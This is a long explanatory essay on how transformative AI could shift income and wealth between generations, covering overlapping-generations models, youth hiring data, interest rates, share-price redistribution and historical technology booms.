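Most of these simulations assume that only one firm can use a piece of software at a time. Many firms can use the same AI model at once, and Benzell and colleagues also simulate software that can be shared in this way. When its owners can charge every user, long-run welfare rises by 11.5 percent. New firms enter whenever entry is profitable, which keeps the value of new software from collapsing. The result depends on this free entry, and lasting losses would become possible again if a few companies could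 keep others out.

Benzell and colleagues offer mixed evidence for their model. The labour share has fallen since the 1970s, as the model predicts. But the model also predicts rising interest rates, and they acknowledge that real rates fell steadily from the mid-1980s. They suggest that some other input, which investors cannot easily produce, has become scarce. A simpler reading is that the shortage of savings central to their model had not appeared by 2018, when they revised the paper.

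### Does the return on saving stay high?

In all the examples where later generations lose, the return on saving rises and never comes back down. This matters because, under competition, the price of a product just covers the cost of its inputs. If machines become cheaper to use and no other input becomes more expensive, firms can afford to pay more for labour, and competition for workers makes them do so. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, conclude that new technology raises average wages if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have in the data. They also find that technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers.

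This conclusion does not hold in Sachs and Kotlikoff's example because one input becomes more expensive. After the jump, the cost of using enough machine power to replace one worker falls from 5.00 to 1.58, but the cost of a unit of skill rises from 5.00 to 15.8. Savers can earn 15.8 on machines, so they will not invest in skills for less.

The disagreement is therefore about whether more investment would push the return back down. More investment in ordinary equipment does lower the return, because each additional machine has fewer workers to operate it and earns less. But a machine that replaces its operator needs no additional worker, so in Sachs and Kotlikoff's example the return stays at 15.8 however much people invest. Caselli and Manning's result is reassuring about machines that still need people, but much less so about transformative AI, unless important work remains that only people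 can do.

### Kotlikoff's complaint about the immortal household

Many models of economic growth contain a single household that lives for ever, representing families in which parents care about their descendants and leave them money. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff complains that this rules out the problem by assumption, because if the household that loses its wages also owns the machines, the winners automatically share with the losers. Kotlikoff's main target is an influential model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which people also keep inventing new tasks for themselves. Kotlikoff sees hardly any evidence that families in rich countries share in this way. Kotlikoff also reports that journals kept rejecting *Robots Are Us* as too conjectural.

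Kotlikoff is right about the logic. Benzell and colleagues say their result would not arise with a single immortal household, because a higher return would immediately lead that household to save more, no matter whose pay had fallen.

Gasteiger and Prettner (2020), in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*, show that automation's effect on long-run growth can depend on whether a model assumes an immortal household or overlapping generations. In their model, robots are perfect substitutes for workers, and output doubles whenever the total stock of machines and robots doubles. An immortal household can reinvest its profits and grow richer for ever. When generations overlap, each one starts with nothing and saves out of a wage that robots hold down, so income per person stops growing and automation is, in their words, "digging its own grave". The result also holds when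 people live for an extra period, or when robots are imperfect substitutes for workers with an elasticity of 2.

Gasteiger and Prettner stress that they are showing how sensitive the forecast is to assumptions about saving, not predicting stagnation. Stagnation is also milder than the outcome Sachs and Kotlikoff describe, since later generations can stop getting richer without becoming poorer than their grandparents.

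They also test a version with altruistic parents who can leave bequests and still find no growth, but the test is weak because productivity is so low that a dollar invested returns only about 53 cents a generation later. If productivity were a little more than three times as high, parents who valued their children's welfare as much as their own would make the family richer without limit. Real families lie between Kotlikoff's selfish generations and the immortal household. *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times*, a short note on the economics of robots, adds that richer families leave a larger share of their income as bequests. The assumption of no bequests is therefore most realistic for children whose parents have little to leave.

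### If owners reinvest their profits

Like workers, owners of capital save, for instance when their companies keep profits instead of paying them out. Edhan and Hellman define "breakaway" as the point at which saving from the income of capital and artificial labour covers all the investment that further automation requires. After that, falling wages can no longer leave the economy short of machines. Automation can bring breakaway closer even while it reduces output, if it moves enough income to owners who reinvest it.

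This undermines the prediction that the economy shrinks for lack of savings, but it does little to help a 25-year-old who owns nothing, because the growing stock of machines belongs to people who already had some. Whether more machines raise or lower wages still depends on how easily artificial labour replaces human labour. Retained profits also do not always add to a country's total saving, because pensioners can sell shares that have risen in value to younger savers and spend the proceeds. The younger savers' money then pays for the pensioners' spending rather than for new machines.

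Other models produce losses without relying on short lives or a shortage of capital. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), novices learn by working alongside experts. Automating the novices' work raises output immediately but leaves fewer capable mentors for the next generation, and the resulting slower growth can outweigh the initial gain. The loss arises because wages cannot fall below zero, which prevents novices from paying experts to take them on. If they could pay, the gains from automation would remain.

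Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models households that plan over an unlimited horizon but cannot insure against their skills losing value. In the pessimistic scenario, automation makes old equipment obsolete so fast that yearly depreciation roughly triples. Low-skilled workers also find it harder to move up, and few households own the profits. Consumption and capital end up lower than without automation. With larger productivity gains, less obsolescence and broader ownership, both end up higher. Bayraktar describes the pessimistic case as a stress test rather than a central estimate, but a rough comparison with US data on AI adoption, pay and share ownership places the United States near the boundary between the two outcomes.

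## What simulations and job data say about each birth cohort

In the small models so far, which generations lose depends on a few invented parameters. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) uses a much larger overlapping-generations model from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, with more than 450 parameters based largely on real data. Among Americans born in 2020, its main AI scenario leaves the low-skilled 49 percent and the high-skilled 70 percent better off than they would be without faster automation. Changing one assumption makes every low-skilled American born before 2060 worse off instead.

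### A simulation with real populations and taxes

The model's 17 regions contain 99 percent of the world's people. Each region has a government with realistic taxes and benefits, and people of every age up to 100 who work, raise children, save, retire and die at realistic ages. Within each cohort, the top 4 percent of earners count as high-skilled, the next 20 percent as middle-skilled and the other 76 percent as low-skilled.

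In Benzell and Ye's model, businesses can automate by switching from their old technology to one that uses more capital and less labour, and they do so where labour is expensive and capital is cheap. In the main scenario, "10x", the American labour share falls ten times as fast over thirty years as Benzell and Ye otherwise expect. Capital's share rises from about 34 percent to 60 percent by 2060, and GDP in 2050 is 71 or 75 percent higher than it would have been (the paper gives both figures).

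Higher pay can explain little of the 49 percent gain for the low-skilled. Their average annual labour income rises by only $10,000 between 2022 and 2060, compared with $350,000 for high-skilled workers, and ordinary growth might have produced that $10,000 anyway. The rest of the low-skilled gain probably comes from higher returns on savings and from public benefits, since spending on benefits grows with GDP in the model. If so, the result depends on low earners being able to save and on governments continuing to raise spending on benefits as GDP grows.

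The result reverses under "skill bias", the assumption that the new technology also shifts income towards the best-paid workers. The low-skilled group's share of GDP then falls from 22 percent to 4 percent by 2060. Everyone in that group born before 2060 loses, and so do middle-skilled people born before 2035. The losers include people who are already old, so the main divide in this scenario is between skill groups rather than generations.

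Benzell and Ye give two reasons why skill bias might occur. Businesses might need a few scarce "architects" to get the most from AI, or AI might mostly automate low-paid work. The second fits current AI poorly, because the occupations most exposed to it tend to be better paid. The first could still hold if the architects are a small elite.

Their policy experiments also divide people by cohort and skill. Paying every American $5,000 a year helps the low-skilled but leaves the other two groups worse off, and it lowers GDP in 2050 by 2 to 3 percent. This holds whether the money comes from an income tax, a consumption tax or the current mix of personal taxes. If one country pays for it with a corporate tax, everyone there is worse off because businesses move abroad.

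A second policy subsidises saving by people aged 21 to 35 and penalises early withdrawals, adding roughly $50,000 to each young adult's savings by 2030. Low-skilled people born between 1980 and 2009 gain. Later cohorts turn 21 after the subsidy has ended and live in a smaller economy, with GDP 0.5 percent lower in 2050 and 5 percent lower in 2100. GDP falls partly because taxes are higher and partly because low-skilled people work less in middle age when they have more income from capital. Most of the extra American saving flows into a world market, so it adds little to investment at home.

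In that world market, American businesses compete for the world's savings, which makes investment more expensive for countries that have not yet automated. China cannot adopt the newest technology until 2046, and growth in India and Africa slows as well. A 25-year-old in one of these countries could be worse off because of American automation even if no machine competes for their job.

### A model in which wages rise

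*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also uses a life-cycle model, but its AI capital raises wages and improves welfare under the baseline settings. Much of the difference from Benzell and Ye's results comes from how the two models represent AI. Benzell and Ye assume a technology that shrinks labour's share of income, so workers gain only if output grows fast enough to make up for it. In the 2026 model, AI makes labour more productive overall unless it replaces workers far more easily than the baseline assumes.

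That model also has only one kind of worker, so it cannot show a low-skilled majority falling behind a skilled elite. Its AI improvement fades over time, whereas the one in Benzell and Ye's model changes production permanently. It assumes that the working-age generation owns the firms and receives their dividends, while retirees live on their savings. This gives the young some of the profits from the start, although in the United States older people own most shares. The model's reassuring result therefore applies to a temporary improvement in tools that help workers, not to AI that takes over most jobs while older people own the companies.

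### When machines take the junior jobs

Both models leave out how beginners become experts. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) builds a model around this step. In "modern" careers, people must do junior work in the first half of their working lives before they can do senior work in the second. "Traditional" jobs require no experience and pay the same throughout. In the model, machines can replace juniors but not seniors.

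In an invented example that uses their formulas and gives senior work two thirds of modern output, a traditional job pays $50,000 a year. One worker could instead earn $37,500 as a junior and $75,000 as a senior. If savings double over the 20 years between the two stages, a young person values a dollar of senior pay at 50 cents, so both careers are worth the same to this worker.

| Cost saving from replacing juniors | Junior pay | Senior pay | Career average | Value when young (junior pay plus half of senior pay) |
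|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | $37,500 | $75,000 | $56,250 | $75,000 |
| 10% | $33,750 | $79,100 | $56,400 | $73,300 |
| 50% | $18,750 | $106,100 | $62,400 | $71,800 |
| 80% | $7,500 | $167,700 | $87,600 | $91,400 |
| Traditional job | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 |

Once machines are 10 percent cheaper than juniors, juniors have to accept 10 percent less pay to compete. Senior pay rises because cheap junior work makes seniors more productive. Average pay over the career barely changes, but more of it comes late, so the worker now prefers the traditional job, where they produce $50,000 a year instead of about $56,400. When many workers make this move, the lost output exceeds what the machines save, so the economy's long-run output falls.

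Asriyan and colleagues prove that output always falls when machines are only just cheaper than the juniors they replace, which they call "so-so automation". With large enough savings, output rises. In the example, the modern career is attractive again at a saving of 80 percent. Output can recover sooner than recruitment, because the people who still choose modern careers produce more. (The example holds the interest rate fixed, while in the full model it adjusts.)

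People who are already senior when the machines arrive do best. In the second row of the table, their pay rises by $4,100 a year, and they never had to accept the lower junior wage. Total output rises at first because the economy still has all the seniors it already trained. The loss in output appears only when a smaller cohort of juniors reaches the senior stage, so good GDP figures in the first years would not rule it out. In the long run, so-so automation leaves everyone in modern careers worse off over their lifetimes, while people in traditional jobs may gain or lose depending on interest rates.

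A ban on the machines would prevent the fall in output but take away the raise for existing seniors. Asriyan and colleagues prove that every policy that prevents the fall hurts someone. In their model, workers can borrow freely against future pay and firms compete freely, so there is no market failure that a government could fix to benefit everybody. The earlier model of novices and mentors did have such a failure, because novices could not pay for training. A government could still protect later generations at the expense of today's seniors, but that would be a choice about fairness.

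The theory applies when AI does junior work and people still do senior work. Automating senior tasks has the opposite effect, raising juniors' pay relative to seniors' and drawing more people into modern careers. The main result does not cover AI that can do both.

Industrial robots provide a partial test. Asriyan and colleagues estimate that robots can do 21 percent of junior tasks and 6 percent of senior ones. In a version of the model fitted to the 1980 US economy, robots that cut costs by 30 percent raise output by 2.6 percent, compared with about 3.5 percent if workers did not respond to the delay in pay.

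Among American industries with similar overall exposure to robots, employment declined by about 10 percent more after 1980 where the exposure fell one standard deviation more heavily on younger workers. The workforce in these industries also grew older, and pay rose more steeply over a career. All three results fit the theory, although import competition could have hit the same industries.

### Are young people already losing work?

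The best-known evidence on AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time American employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81).

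The 19 percent is the gap between young people's employment in exposed jobs and in other jobs. Other jobs seem to have made up for most of the shortfall, since total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Employers hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI but did not dismiss more of them. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to carry out tasks rather than to help with them. For workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where Claude mostly helps. This pattern resembles Asriyan and colleagues' account, in which automating junior work benefits senior workers. But in their theory the effect comes through pay, and base pay has hardly diverged by age or exposure, although starting pay rose modestly faster for older people hired into exposed jobs.

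Comparing occupations in this way cannot show that AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue against attributing it to AI. Interest rates are one alternative explanation, since they started to rise in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find almost the same decline after accounting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. But their sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 that mostly affected goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the recent increases affected office work.

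Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The gap shrinks to 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation. The 9-point figure is the better estimate of AI's effect if something other than AI hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is good at the knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

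The most serious doubt comes from national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a government survey whose result is also consistent with no gap. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In their 2026 summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. The 19 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to the loss among young Americans in general.

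French data also suggest that first jobs have become harder to get. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports on a study of more than 1,500 occupations by the French central bank and the business school HEC. Since November 2022, hires of 21- to 29-year-olds on permanent contracts have fallen by 28.3 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. The gap is smaller for older workers. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss for young people at 75,000 permanent contracts a year.

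The Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that fewer contracts are ending too, so people who have jobs tend to keep them. The number of young people in these jobs therefore need not have fallen as much as hiring, which fell 28 percent. Firms that report intensive use of AI do not differ clearly from others in total employment. This comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of actual use, but firms that adopt AI may have been growing faster anyway, which would hide any jobs AI removed.

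A weak economy can also make first jobs scarce. *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (Örebro University, 2026) describes Swedish research in which the weak economy explains most of the drop in job advertisements, but employment in AI-related fields is shifting from younger to older workers.

### From jobs to pay and saving

Lower hiring would affect young people's wealth only if it reduced what they earn and save. The ADP records contain the base pay of people who have jobs, so they do not show how much less someone earns after failing to enter an exposed occupation. That person might take a job that pays nearly as well, or might spend two years looking for one. Neither the American nor the French job data include savings, so they provide no direct evidence of how lower hiring affects wealth.

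Even a short delay in saving can be costly, because early savings have the longest time to grow. Someone who saves $5,000 at the start of each year from age 25 to 64 and earns 5 percent a year after inflation will have about $634,000 at 65. Missing the first two payments reduces that total by $69,000, or 11 percent, although they make up only 5 percent of the money paid in.

The Fed attributes the recent fall in young families' wealth mainly to private businesses, so the fall is not clear evidence of lower pay. Lower saving by the young would not be clear evidence either. In Benzell and Ye's simulation, people initially run down their savings because they expect AI to make them richer later.

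### Gains that need no assets

Cheaper goods help even people who own no assets. The wage results above already include this benefit, since real wages measure what pay can buy, so counting it again would exaggerate the gain. Cheaper goods favour the young in one way, because they have more years in which to benefit. If prices fell by 1 percent a year relative to income, a 65-year-old with 20 years to live could buy about 11 percent more on average over those years than at today's prices. A 25-year-old with 60 years to live could buy about 37 percent more.

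Genre and Parpais report on an early 2026 survey of about 7,000 French firms, which expect AI to raise productivity over the next three years but do not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If the firms are right, the early gains will go to profits or pay before they reach customers.

The gains from better medicine are harder to assign to a generation. A new treatment for heart disease helps today's 65-year-olds first, but today's 25-year-olds will probably get a better and cheaper version when they need it decades later. Benzell and Ye leave the effects of longer lifespans to future work, so their 49 percent figure excludes these gains.

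In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, people who expect to live longer spend less and have fewer children to save for a longer retirement, which at first lowers welfare. Their extra saving then builds up capital, which reduces returns but raises wages. Medicine that extends lives could therefore help young workers who own nothing by raising their wages, even before they need any treatment.

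Higher returns, by contrast, help the young only in proportion to what they save. Benzell and Ye expect the worldwide return on investment to fall below 3 percent over the next three decades without transformative AI, and to be much higher with it. For example, saving $5,000 at the end of each year for 40 years produces about $377,000 at a 3 percent return and $774,000 at 6 percent. At the higher return, a worker who had planned to save 10 percent of pay could reach the same sum by saving just under 5 percent, so a lasting pay cut of about 5 percent would cancel the benefit.

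## What a rise in share prices gives to holders and costs later buyers

A higher return helps young savers only if it is still available when they buy, and with company shares it often isn't. When investors come to expect larger profits from AI, they bid up shares in the companies likely to earn them until new buyers can expect only the going return. The people who already held the shares gain the value of the extra profits, including profits that will arrive decades later.

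The standard formula for a share whose dividend grows at a steady rate is:

Price = next year's dividend / (discount rate − growth rate)

With a dividend of $4, a discount rate of 5 percent and growth of 1 percent, the price is 4/0.04, or $100. A buyer earns 4 percent in dividends and 1 percent from the share's growth in value, which add up to the required 5 percent. The table keeps growth at 1 percent and changes the other numbers.

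| What changes | Dividend | Discount rate | Price | First-year dividends on $1,000 invested afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4 | 5% | $100 | $40 |
| Dividend doubles | $8 | 5% | $200 | $40 |
| Dividend doubles, discount rate rises | $8 | 9% | $100 | $80 |
| Discount rate falls | $4 | 3% | $200 | $20 |

If the dividend doubles and investors still require a 5 percent return, holders' shares double in value. A 25-year-old who starts saving afterwards gets the same $40 as before, and so neither loses nor gains from the boom. If the required return, or discount rate, also rises to 9 percent, the share price stays at $100 and the 25-year-old gets $80. Existing holders also receive twice the dividends, but no more per dollar of share value than later buyers. If profits don't change and the discount rate falls enough to double the price, holders gain at the expense of later buyers,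 who pay twice as much for the same income.

Shareholders gain as soon as investors expect higher profits. Suppose investors learn today that dividends will double in ten years' time. At a constant discount rate of 5 percent, the share price rises at once from $100 to about $168. Someone who buys the next day and holds the share through the doubling still earns only 5 percent a year.

News usually arrives gradually, though, so a worker who pays into a 401(k) every month owns a few more shares each time expectations rise and collects a small part of each gain.

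### Would AI push up the discount rate?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expecting transformative AI would raise real (after-inflation) interest rates. They define beneficial transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings. Expecting AI to cause human extinction would also raise rates, because people who don't expect to survive have less reason to save.

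Chow and colleagues' evidence comes from ordinary growth. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They call this pattern only suggestive because the observations overlap. They find the same link when they compare changes in long-term growth forecasts with changes in real rates, and when they treat bursts of valuable patents as good news about growth. Survey data from 89 countries give similar results. This evidence supports the direction of the effect, but none of it tests growth near 30 percent.

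The effect on share prices is less clear, because faster growth raises both future dividends and the rate at which investors discount them. Which of them wins depends on the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily people postpone spending when saving pays more. In the simplest models, the discount rate rises by the increase in growth divided by this elasticity. Suppose growth in dividends and in people's spending rises from 1 to 3 percent:

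- With an elasticity of 0.5, the discount rate goes from 5 to 9 percent and the $100 share falls to $67.
- With an elasticity of 1, the discount rate goes to 7 percent and the price doesn't move.
- With an elasticity of 2, the discount rate goes only to 6 percent and the price rises to $133.

A rising capital share would tilt all three results towards existing holders, because dividends would then grow faster than the average person's spending.

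AI could also raise interest rates by making people compete to be rich when it arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect machines to replace all human labour at an unknown date. On that date, each household receives a share of the machines' labour that depends on its wealth. In the main version, a household that is 10 percent richer than another gets 10 percent more of that labour.

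With this contest, the one-year interest rate starts at 9.9 percent if households believe the AI forecasts of the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and at 16.3 percent if they believe those on the forecasting site Metaculus. Without it, the rate is about 3 percent in both cases. The contest raises thirty-year rates less, from 7.2 to 12.2 percent under Cotra's forecasts and from 5.7 to 12.5 percent under those on Metaculus. The return on ordinary capital falls as savings pile up, but the interest rate stays high because a household that lends its money gives up the chance to own capital and claim more of the AI labour.

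Savings begin at around 80 percent of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. The households are also equally wealthy and live forever, so they all save heavily and none becomes richer than the others. In a real population, a 65-year-old would start with far more wealth than a 25-year-old, and a high interest rate would do little to compensate the 25-year-old, who has almost nothing to lend.

Maresca has since reached the opposite conclusion about safe interest rates. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the newer model rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return that investors require for holding shares instead of safe bonds, rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. The discount rate for shares is the safe rate plus this premium, so it can be very high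 even when bonds pay almost nothing. A young saver who accepted the risk of shares would earn a high return on average, while one who held only safe bonds would earn almost nothing.

### Interest rates and share prices in 2025 and 2026

The 30-year real interest rate was 2.75 percent at the end of March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years, as Halperin notes in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). That is within the historical range and far below what Halperin would expect if investors were confident of explosive growth in the next 20 or 30 years. Long-term rates had risen by 3 to 4 percentage points since the depths of the pandemic, which Halperin attributes mostly to central banks' fight against inflation. Borrowing by AI companies probably also contributed. Meta alone had issued a bond of about $27 billion to pay for data centres.

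Share prices rose over the same period. They can rise alongside the discount rate only if investors expect much higher profits or have become less worried about risk. In the example above, a price of $110 at a discount rate of 6 percent requires an expected dividend of $5.50, compared with the original $4. Existing holders have therefore had a windfall, and new savers can earn more on safe bonds than they could in 2021. This is far from the case in which a higher discount rate cancels the whole rise in price.

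Bond yields have instead fallen around the release of new AI models. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studies 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

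To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the result for all 30 dates holds after correcting for the number of bonds they tested. In a window of 30 days on either side, the result for the 17 "faster" releases still holds after the correction, but the result for all 30 does not. Data in PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* fit the same pattern. A measure of expected real rates rises by about 1 percentage point from January 2023 onwards, but falls by about 1 point in total on the 43 days with significant releases.

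Investors may see each release as bad news for growth, or as making extreme outcomes, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss three explanations that fit faster growth. The gains may go to households that own risky assets, so buyers of safe bonds expect less for themselves, as in Maresca's newer model. The gains may instead go to rich people who save most of what they receive, which would increase the demand for safe assets. Or faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Under the first two explanations, a young saver who owns few shares would earn less on bonds and would have missed the gain on shares.

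Neither the S&P 500 nor the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia moved clearly around the release dates, so any windfall for shareholders is hard to trace to particular advances in AI. There may still be a windfall, because share prices are noisy and investors may raise their expectations between releases, for instance when companies report their profits.

In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low long-term interest rates meant either that transformative AI is a long way off or that financial markets are badly wrong. The second would be better for the young, because if share prices don't yet reflect most of AI's future profits, a 25-year-old can still buy before they do. But a 25-year-old with $8,000 in a retirement account would gain only $8,000 even if the account doubled in value.

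### Sellers gain and buyers lose

A retired couple whose shares double in price are richer on paper, but if the dividends haven't changed and they never sell, they can spend only what they could before. Fagereng, Gomez and colleagues (2025) generalize this in *Asset-Price Redistribution*. A rise in price with unchanged dividends helps people in proportion to how much they sell, rather than how much they own, and hurts them in proportion to how much they buy.

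Welfare gain = the sum, over all years t, of (net sales in year t × price deviation in year t) / R^t

The price deviation is the actual price minus what the price would have been if it had grown only as fast as dividends. R is 1 plus the discount rate, so later trades count for less. Net sales are negative for a buyer. The result is the amount of money that would have done the person as much good or harm as the change in prices. The formula is exact only for small changes. Fagereng and colleagues extend it to cases where dividends and wages also change. All holders gain from higher dividends, whether or not they sell.

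As an invented example, take a share that pays $4 with no growth, so that a discount rate of 4 percent gives a price of $100. A 65-year-old owns 3,000 of these shares, sells 100 a year for 20 years and leaves the last 1,000 to heirs who keep them. A 30-year-old buys 100 a year for 35 years, then sells them all in equal amounts over 20 years of retirement. Now let the price, the dividend or both rise by a tenth for good:

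| What changes | 65-year-old and heirs | 30-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Price rises to $110, dividend stays at $4 | +$14,100 | −$13,100 |
| Price rises to $110, dividend rises to $4.40 | +$30,000 | 0 |
| Price stays at $100, dividend rises to $4.40 | +$15,900 | +$13,100 |

In all three cases the 30-year-old buys shares before selling any, which is why a higher price leaves them worse off. Buying costs an extra $1,000 a year, or $19,400 in present value. Selling at the higher price in retirement recovers only $6,300 of that, because the sales come so much later. If the price fell back to $100 before they retired, they would recover none of the $19,400.

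An AI boom that raises profits belongs in the lower two rows, so the 30-year-old does not lose through the share market. Whether this person gains depends on how far the discount rate rises. The amounts are also small compared with possible changes in pay. A permanent 2 percent cut in a $50,000 salary costs the 30-year-old as much as paying $110 instead of $100 for every share.

### What happened in Norway

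Fagereng and colleagues applied their rule to the purchases and sales of everyone in Norway who was an adult at some point between 1994 and 2019, when asset prices rose much faster than the income from assets. The extended estimates in the right-hand column allow for uncertain incomes, limits on borrowing, large price changes and trades after 2019.

| Age at the end of 1993 | Average gain, basic formula | Average gain, extended |
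|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | −$12,600 | −$4,300 |
| 20–40 | +$25,400 | +$42,800 |
| 40–60 | +$25,300 | +$39,300 |
| 60–80 | +$10,600 | +$10,900 |

Rising prices redistributed resources from the young to the old, but people in their twenties and thirties when the boom began did as well as those in middle age, partly because falling interest rates made their mortgages cheaper. The losers were still children at that point and later had to buy their first homes at the higher prices.

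Gains and losses varied far more between individuals than between cohorts. The person at the 1st percentile lost $185,000 and the person at the 99th gained $273,000. The rise in people's paper wealth was also a poor measure of how much they gained. For the richest 1 percent of each cohort, assets rose in value by 44.5 percent of total wealth (including future earnings), but the gain under the formula was only 3.1 percent.

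The main weakness of this evidence for AI is that most of the effect comes from house prices. Norwegians traded few shares, and share prices rose only modestly relative to company profits, so shares contributed almost nothing to the average effect. Americans who put part of every pay cheque into the stock market are more exposed to share prices. The calculation also leaves out dividend growth, which an AI boom would bring and which would benefit people who never sell.

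Norway's government lost out because its wealth fund was a net saver while returns were falling. Fagereng and colleagues point out that this leaves less money for future pensions and other benefits, so the same young people may pay twice.

*Financial and Total Wealth Inequality*, an American study by Greenwald, Leombroni and colleagues, similarly finds that falling interest rates harm young people with little wealth the most and benefit wealthy older people.

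### New companies and the limits of an index fund

So far, existing companies have earned all the extra profits. But new companies may earn much of the money from AI, partly by taking customers from old ones. Economists call this danger to existing shareholders displacement risk. *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* (Panageas, Kogan and Garleanu, 2009) bases its model on the fact that new entrants threaten the profits of all existing firms at once. Shareholders can't avoid this threat by holding a little of every company, because the new companies aren't on the market yet.

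Suppose all listed companies together pay $4 billion in dividends and are worth $100 billion. AI doubles total dividends to $8 billion, but new companies earn $5 billion of this and the old ones only $3 billion. If the ratio of price to dividends stays the same, the old companies are now worth $75 billion and the new ones $125 billion. The market has doubled in value, but someone who held every share beforehand has lost a quarter of their money. An index fund has to buy the new companies' shares at the full price when they list.

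The $125 billion goes mainly to founders, early employees and the investors who backed them. In *Drifting apart*, Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015) attribute a significant part of the growth in total market value to new firms, and stress that the gains from creating them go to a small part of the population. Growth in the stock market's total value therefore overstates an ordinary saver's return from owning it.

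Displacement therefore moves wealth from old to young, whereas a general rise in share prices moves it from young to old. Older people hold the shares that lose value, and the people who start new companies are often younger. But very few young people receive any of this wealth. In *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2025), young firms disrupt old ones, and a few of the innovators take most of the reward.

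Investors who know that new competitors could ruin existing companies pay less for those companies' shares. The lower price partly compensates later buyers, because it raises their return if the companies they buy escape the damage. If the risk added 1 percentage point to the discount rate in the first example, the $100 share would cost $80.

Shares in AI companies that are already listed may instead be expensive, because they offer insurance: they would probably do well if AI destroyed people's other income. In the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper that AI agents wrote apart from its preface, investors can't buy privately held AI capital, so they pay extra for the listed AI shares that come closest to it. A young worker whose pay is at risk needs this insurance most but has the least money to buy it. The insurance would also fail if the worker lost the job to a company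 they could never have invested in.

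## Who gained from past technology booms

Earlier technology booms did not reliably reward existing shareholders. Investors who held American technology shares from the start of 1995 were still ahead when prices hit bottom in 2002. But the owners of big American companies in 1968 lost ground for decades to computer firms, most of them founded after 1968.

The table compares someone who bought shares at the peak of each boom with someone who owned shares beforehand and never sold. The waits after 1929 and 1973 allow for inflation and reinvested dividends. The internet row uses the price of the Nasdaq, an index dominated by US technology shares.

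| Boom | Fall in share prices | Wait for the peak buyer to break even | Position of the earlier owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 64%, 1845–49 | More than 4 years | Down about a quarter in 1849 |
| Electricity and cars, US | 80% after inflation, 1929–32 | About 7 years | Level with 1920 in 1932, plus dividends |
| Computing, US | 48%, 1973–74 | About 12 years | Far behind the growth of the economy in 1996 |
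| Internet, US | 78%, 2000–02 | 15 years | Up by nearly half in 2002 |

### British railways in the 1840s

British railway shares more than doubled in price between 1843 and the autumn of 1845, while promoters proposed hundreds of new lines. By the end of 1849 the best-known index had fallen 64 percent. People who already owned railway shares in 1843 therefore gained only if they sold in time.

Britain's railway network grew from 2,240 to 6,621 miles between 1844 and 1850, as too many companies built too many lines. Yearly revenue per mile fell from £3,280 to £2,080. A mile cost about £35,000 to build, so revenue fell from 9 percent of the building cost to 6 percent, before running costs. The older companies also promoted new routes, and merged with rivals, to protect their positions. Campbell and Turner, in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain*, defend this as a sensible strategy.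 The older companies' shareholders still lost heavily, while passengers and shippers got a network about three times as large.

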